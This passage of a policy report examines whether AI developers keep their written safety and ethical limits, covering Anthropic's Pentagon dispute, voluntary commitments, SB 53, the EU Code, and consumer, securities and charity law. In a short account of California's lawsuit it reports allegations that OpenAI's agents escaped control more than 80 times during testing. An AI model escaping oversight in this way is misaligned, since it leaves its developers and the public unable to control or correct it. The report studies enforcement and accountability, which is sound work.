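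Anthropic had more at stake than its Pentagon agreement, which was worth up to $200 million over two years. It told the district court that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", and that over 100 business customers had contacted it with concerns about dealing with it. A plaintiff has reason to give a high estimate of its losses. An injunction on 26 March limited the immediate damage, and Anthropic's stock market debut in November was still very large. But the company knew roughly what Hegseth was threatening when it refused, which makes this one of the clearest cases of an AI developer accepting a large commercial risk to keep a written limit.

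Courts have since disagreed about whether the government acted against Anthropic in retaliation. On 27 August District Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. As in the census case, the government documented its reasons after it had made its decision. Its entire written rationale was a four-page memo dated 2 March, after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. Two days later the memo's author, Under Secretary Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about their draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." That is hard to reconcile with the memo's description of Anthropic as a hostile company posing an unacceptable risk.

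A federal appeals court in Washington took a different view of a parallel designation made under another law. In April it refused to suspend that designation, saying that Anthropic's refusal to change the contract had prompted it (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's support for regulating AI (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). The judges also took seriously the danger that an overly constrained model could fail during a military operation (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

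On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

The disagreement matters for judging written reasons. If the appeals court is right, Anthropic faced consequences for keeping two clauses in a contract. If Lin is right, the consequences came largely from explaining those clauses in public, and a company that refused quietly might have lost only the sale. In that case, publishing a moral rationale for a limit can make the limit harder to keep as well as harder to abandon.

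### How much the limits allowed

Anthropic's two limits ruled out little of what armed forces do. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Before any of the punishments, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use. In February he also said publicly that the company had never objected to any particular operation.

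News organisations reported that American forces used Claude in the campaign against Iran, and Amodei replied that such use would not breach the company's red lines. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reports that the military confirmed using such tools and said that people make the final decisions. If they do, Amodei was right about the wording of the red lines. A model that helps officers choose targets is not an autonomous weapon as long as an officer decides whether to strike, even if the officer has little time to question its advice.

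A narrow limit is easier to defend when it becomes expensive to keep, because the company gives up less business the rest of the time. Since Anthropic's limit is narrow, its refusal is evidence only about two uses of Claude, not about the company's willingness to take part in war.

### What the written limits added

Several explanations for Anthropic's refusal don't depend on its written ethical rationale. Albergotti reports that the company's stand was popular with its employees, and some might have left if it had given way. Its reputation for caution also helps it sell Claude. But Anthropic was defending the same limits in private emails from December, before newspapers reported the dispute, which is evidence against the idea that it took the position for publicity.

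Technical unreadiness explains part of Anthropic's refusal, since any manufacturer might decline to sell a product for a use in which it could kill the wrong people. It explains the objection to surveillance less well. Anthropic did warn that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, but its main objection was about rights, and a more capable model would make the threat to rights worse.

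The leaders' own convictions are the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. In a January essay, Amodei called for "bright red lines" against AI abuses by democratic governments, and Anthropic told the court that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". Leaders who believed this would probably have refused the military's demands even if their existing contract had not mentioned surveillance or weapons.

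The restrictions that Anthropic gave up support this explanation. They were in the same usage policy as the two it kept, and the same customer made the same demand about all of them. If writing a restriction down were enough to make the company keep it, Anthropic would have defended them all. Nor was a written limit necessary for a refusal, since Google withdrew from the drone contest, apparently on ethical grounds, a year after deleting the relevant pledge.

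The text could still have made Anthropic's refusal easier. The Pentagon had accepted the two limits since 2024 and had given Anthropic a top secret clearance with those limits in force. Anthropic therefore only had to decline a change, whereas OpenAI had to negotiate its limits into a new agreement. Because Anthropic's limits were already in writing, everyone could also see exactly what it was refusing to give up. Amodei's public statement then made backing down more embarrassing. But he issued it after Hegseth's ultimatum, so it could have affected only the last day of the decision and the talks that followed.

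Two sets of records would show how much this mattered. Anthropic's internal messages from the winter might show whether anyone wanted to accept the Pentagon's terms and, if so, whether the existing policy or Amodei's opposition stopped them. The draft contract that Michael praised on 4 March would show whether Anthropic was by then willing to weaken either limit. The company had apparently shown some flexibility in December, when, by Michael's account, it suggested that the Pentagon could call to request an exception to one of its red lines.

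Anthropic's reasons also imply what it should do next. If unreliability is the main objection to using Claude in autonomous weapons, the company should become more willing to permit this as its models improve, and it should be able to specify the tests they would have to pass. Better models would not weaken the objection to mass surveillance. If Anthropic drops the surveillance limit to regain Pentagon business and cites better models as the reason, that would look like post hoc rationalisation.

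## Checking who outside the company can enforce the text

Anthropic kept its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons even though no outsider could have forced it to. Courts later disagreed about whether the government had unlawfully punished the company. Less determined leaders may keep a written promise only if someone outside their company can enforce it.

### How well companies kept promises nobody could enforce

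In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangers, protecting model weights and reporting on safety. The companies faced no penalty for breaking these commitments, and the White House set up no system for checking whether they kept them.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looks for evidence of each in documents that the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company independently and agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

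The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best, with 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple did worst, with four. Some promises did far better than others:

| Promise | Companies with public evidence of keeping it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what models can do | 16 |
| Report what people should not use them for | 15 |
| Share safety information with government | 2 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |
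| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Every company reported its models' capabilities, which it would presumably have done anyway to attract customers. Protecting model weights is expensive and brings in few sales. Companies scored an average of 17% on that commitment, and 11 scored zero. We would expect this pattern if commercial interest explained most of the compliance.

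The scores measure what companies disclosed, though, and most of the commitments didn't require them to disclose anything. A company may protect its weights well without disclosing how. The scoring was also generous in places. Meta received credit for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The study also has no comparison group of companies that made no promises, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that the commitments had changed anything.

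In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compared six ways of governing AI and judged that voluntary commitments by leading developers had the weakest institutional design. Rost rated accountability strong for AI medical devices, where the Food and Drug Administration can order recalls and withdraw a product's authorisation. These are one analyst's ratings, but they agree with the evidence from medical review boards, whose authority also comes from law.

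In February 2026 Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported that most management of AI risks was still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into legal requirements. Outsiders now have several ways to enforce what a developer has written:

| Law | What it can enforce | Who can act | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A developer's published safety framework | State attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
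| EU AI Act | Duties to assess and reduce serious risks | European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Consumer protection law | Bans on misleading the public | Federal and state officials, some private plaintiffs | Court orders, sometimes penalties |
| Securities law | Bans on misleading investors | Investors and the financial regulator | Damages and penalties |
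| Charity law | OpenAI's founding purpose | Attorneys general of California and Delaware | Court orders |

### California makes companies follow their own frameworks

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

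Under California's SB 53, a company that fails to comply with its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. This makes it harder to separate the text's influence on a decision from the law's. The company has a legal duty to maintain a safeguard because it wrote that safeguard into its framework, which would add nothing if the law required the safeguard directly. The law and the text therefore constrain the company together.

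The duty to justify changes also gives written reasons a legal role they rarely have. But a company can satisfy that duty with a respectable argument that had nothing to do with the decision, as the Commerce Department did in the census case until the courts saw its internal records. SB 53 separately prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which might cover an invented justification. Legislators weakened that prohibition late in the process by exempting statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

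The same amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. For the smallest company with these duties, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and for Anthropic or OpenAI it is a far smaller share. Fines for several violations could add up, but a company deciding whether to delay an important model would probably worry more about the publicity than the fine.

The attorney general also needs to know that a violation has happened. SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers, and the law firm Steptoe notes that these employees can sue if the company retaliates. But late amendments removed contractors from this protection, and Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that the amendments also narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. Companies must report certain serious incidents themselves, but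 Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the threshold for reporting.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the Preparedness Framework required for models rated High in hacking. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act independently for long periods. If a court accepted that kind of answer, a company could escape liability because it had written its framework ambiguously.

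An investigator should also check which document the law covers. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. Breaking a promise in the voluntary policy might still mislead the public, but it wouldn't necessarily breach the framework that SB 53 requires Anthropic to follow.

### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to do this. Signing it is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign still has to show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements.

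Signatories must give the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, unredacted access to their safety frameworks. They must also send the office any update within five business days of confirming it, with a record of how and why the framework changed. Unannounced changes of the kind Zhu counted should therefore be harder to hide from the office. The public may learn much less, since the office does not have to publish what it receives.

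The Code also has each company define the levels of risk it will accept, and allows it to proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable by its own criteria. The Commission can therefore ask whether those criteria are good enough, as well as whether the company applied them. It has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026, so its record doesn't yet show how strictly it will use that power.

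### Treating a broken promise as deception

American consumer law can apply to a safety promise even if no statute requires the company to make it. The Federal Trade Commission can act against statements that are likely to mislead customers about something that matters to them, and it has long treated broken privacy policies as deceptive. It usually can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order against the company and seek penalties for violations of that order. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated an earlier privacy order.

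An FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026). The inquiry concerns possible unfair or deceptive acts, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of reports by American broadcasters (*FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks*, 2026). The FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic in October (Washenko, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, 2026). These could give officials the internal records that outsiders usually lack, but an investigation does not establish that anyone broke the law.

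California went further and sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face breach. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while it missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The state still has to prove these allegations. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had improved safety since the summer.

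OpenAI's texts play a different role in each accusation. A public assurance can mislead people if it is false. An internal policy that the public never saw can't, but it can show that OpenAI knew which precautions were necessary. A company's own document may therefore help prove a case against it even if it was never a promise to outsiders.

The complaint's title page cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, but not SB 53. A nuisance claim concerns conduct that endangers the public, so it doesn't depend on a promise. If California won on that claim alone, OpenAI would be liable whatever it had written about safety. Whether the case is evidence that safety documents constrain companies therefore depends on which claims succeed.

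The suit also shows how hard it is for outsiders to get evidence. California says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If a state attorney general has this much trouble, a journalist or customer is unlikely to find out whether a company followed its own policy.

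Private groups can sue under the unfair-competition law too, but they generally have to show that they lost money or property, and they can't collect civil penalties. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which the fund brought with Public Citizen and two other organisations, seeks court orders against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. A successful case could affect how all five develop AI, but the plaintiffs must first show that they are entitled to sue.

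### What shareholders can enforce

Investors can sue a company whose false statements misled them, but American courts have often refused to treat a code of ethics as such a statement. In *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017), shareholders sued after the chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned over violations of the company's standards of conduct, which he had publicly promoted. The federal appeals court for the western states called such a code "inherently aspirational" and ruled that publishing it did not imply that everyone at the company obeyed it.

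*Singh v. Cigna* (2019) reached a similar result. The health insurer Cigna had said it was committed to integrity and had policies for complying with the law. Its share price fell after regulators found serious failures in its Medicare business. The appeals court in New York held that the statements were too general for investors to rely on. It called those in the code of ethics "a textbook example" of puffery, meaning vague praise that no sensible investor takes literally.

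These rulings support Munn's complaint about vague principles. If judges think reasonable investors should ignore a company's statement that it values integrity, it is hard to see why anyone else should rely on it. But a more specific statement can have legal force. In 2018 a federal judge let shareholders sue the jewellery company Signet partly because its code said it based employment decisions solely on merit. The shareholders alleged that managers had demanded sexual favours in return for promotions.

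By the same reasoning, a safety framework with defined thresholds should be easier to enforce than a list of principles. Anthropic's statement in its November filing that it had met its research threshold is much more specific than a commitment to safety. Courts are more lenient about forecasts and opinions, but under the Supreme Court's 2015 *Omnicare* decision, even an opinion in such a filing can be misleading if the company omits important facts about its basis.

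Securities law protects investors, not the people an AI model might harm. Investors have little reason to sue over a broken safety promise unless the share price falls, and they might equally sue a company for hiding the cost of its safeguards. The law is therefore more likely to make companies describe their safety work accurately than to make them do more of it.

Shareholders in Anthropic and OpenAI have another possible route, because both companies are public benefit corporations. Under Delaware law, directors of such a company must balance profits against its stated public benefit and the interests of people it affects. Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, and they need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million. Directors have wide discretion over this balance, so a shareholder would probably struggle to win a case about a single launch.

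### OpenAI's mission as a legal obligation

OpenAI's founding mission has more legal force than most statements of corporate purpose. The organisation began in 2015 as a non-profit intended to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, and the law restricts how a charity can use assets it holds for such a purpose. State attorneys general can go to court if they think a charity is misusing those assets.

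In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure in which a for-profit company would run its business and the non-profit would no longer control it. In May 2025 OpenAI said it had decided to keep the non-profit in control after talking to civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

This is among the best evidence that a written moral purpose has constrained an AI developer. OpenAI wrote the purpose nine years before it proposed the restructuring, and it gave up part of its publicly announced plan even though it wanted a more conventional structure to attract investors. Elon Musk's lawsuit and a campaign by critics may also have influenced the decision. But the attorneys general had authority over the restructuring because OpenAI had committed its assets to a charitable purpose, so the text mattered even if the pressure came from the officials.

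The constraint was only partial, because OpenAI still got a structure that suited investors better. In October 2025 the attorneys general agreed not to oppose the restructuring, subject to conditions:

- The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the business.
- On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not the financial interests of shareholders.
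- The Foundation's safety committee can require precautions, including stopping the release of a model.

The last condition gives a committee a veto, which most ethics staff at technology companies lack. But its members depend on the company for information, and an unused veto may mean either that OpenAI has behaved carefully or that the committee has been reluctant to object. Minutes from the weeks before the Astra release would show whether the committee asked for anything executives hadn't already planned.

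Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI and a donor to it, sued to enforce its mission, arguing that its leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted that finding, so OpenAI won without the court deciding whether it had broken its founding promises. The result suggests that donors can't be relied on to enforce a mission, and it leaves the attorneys general best placed to do so.

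### Whether enforcement makes promises vaguer

The rulings on ethics codes give companies a reason to avoid specific promises. A lawyer can prove that a company failed to run a named test before a launch, but would struggle to prove that it failed to take safety seriously. California's complaint adds to this incentive by using OpenAI's internal policies against the company. If companies respond by removing everything specific, they will comply with their texts without being constrained by them.

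SB 53's penalty is probably too small to constrain a large developer by itself. Suits under consumer and securities law are a greater threat because they can cost much more and expose internal messages. Companies may also want to keep specific promises that help them win customers or recruit staff.

The evidence since January 2026 is mixed. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its broad commitment to pause. But Karnofsky had been pushing for that change since February 2025, seven months before the governor signed the law, and OpenAI had added its clause about competitors by April 2025. Fear of enforcement may have influenced the final wording of Anthropic's policy, but it can't explain why the company began to reconsider its commitments.

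Some newer wording is also more specific, such as Anthropic's July 2026 threshold for automated research. A company trying only to avoid liability would probably not have written such a precise threshold, or later told investors it had met it.

Governments can reduce the incentive to be vague by specifying what a framework must contain, as the EU Code does in some detail. California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be, one of the main choices in carrying out its law (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, *Trust but Verify*, 2026). The decision will matter beyond the state because New York and Illinois have also passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). But overly rigid requirements could make companies run tests that newer models have made useless, which was one of Anthropic's complaints about its own earlier policy.

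Researchers could test whether SB 53 changed developers' commitments by rating how specific and binding each commitment was before and after January 2026, then comparing developers above and below the law's revenue threshold. Large and small developers differ in other ways, so a comparison within one company, such as between Anthropic's compliance framework and its voluntary policy, would be more convincing. If the framework loses specific promises while similar ones remain in the policy, fear of enforcement will be a likely explanation.
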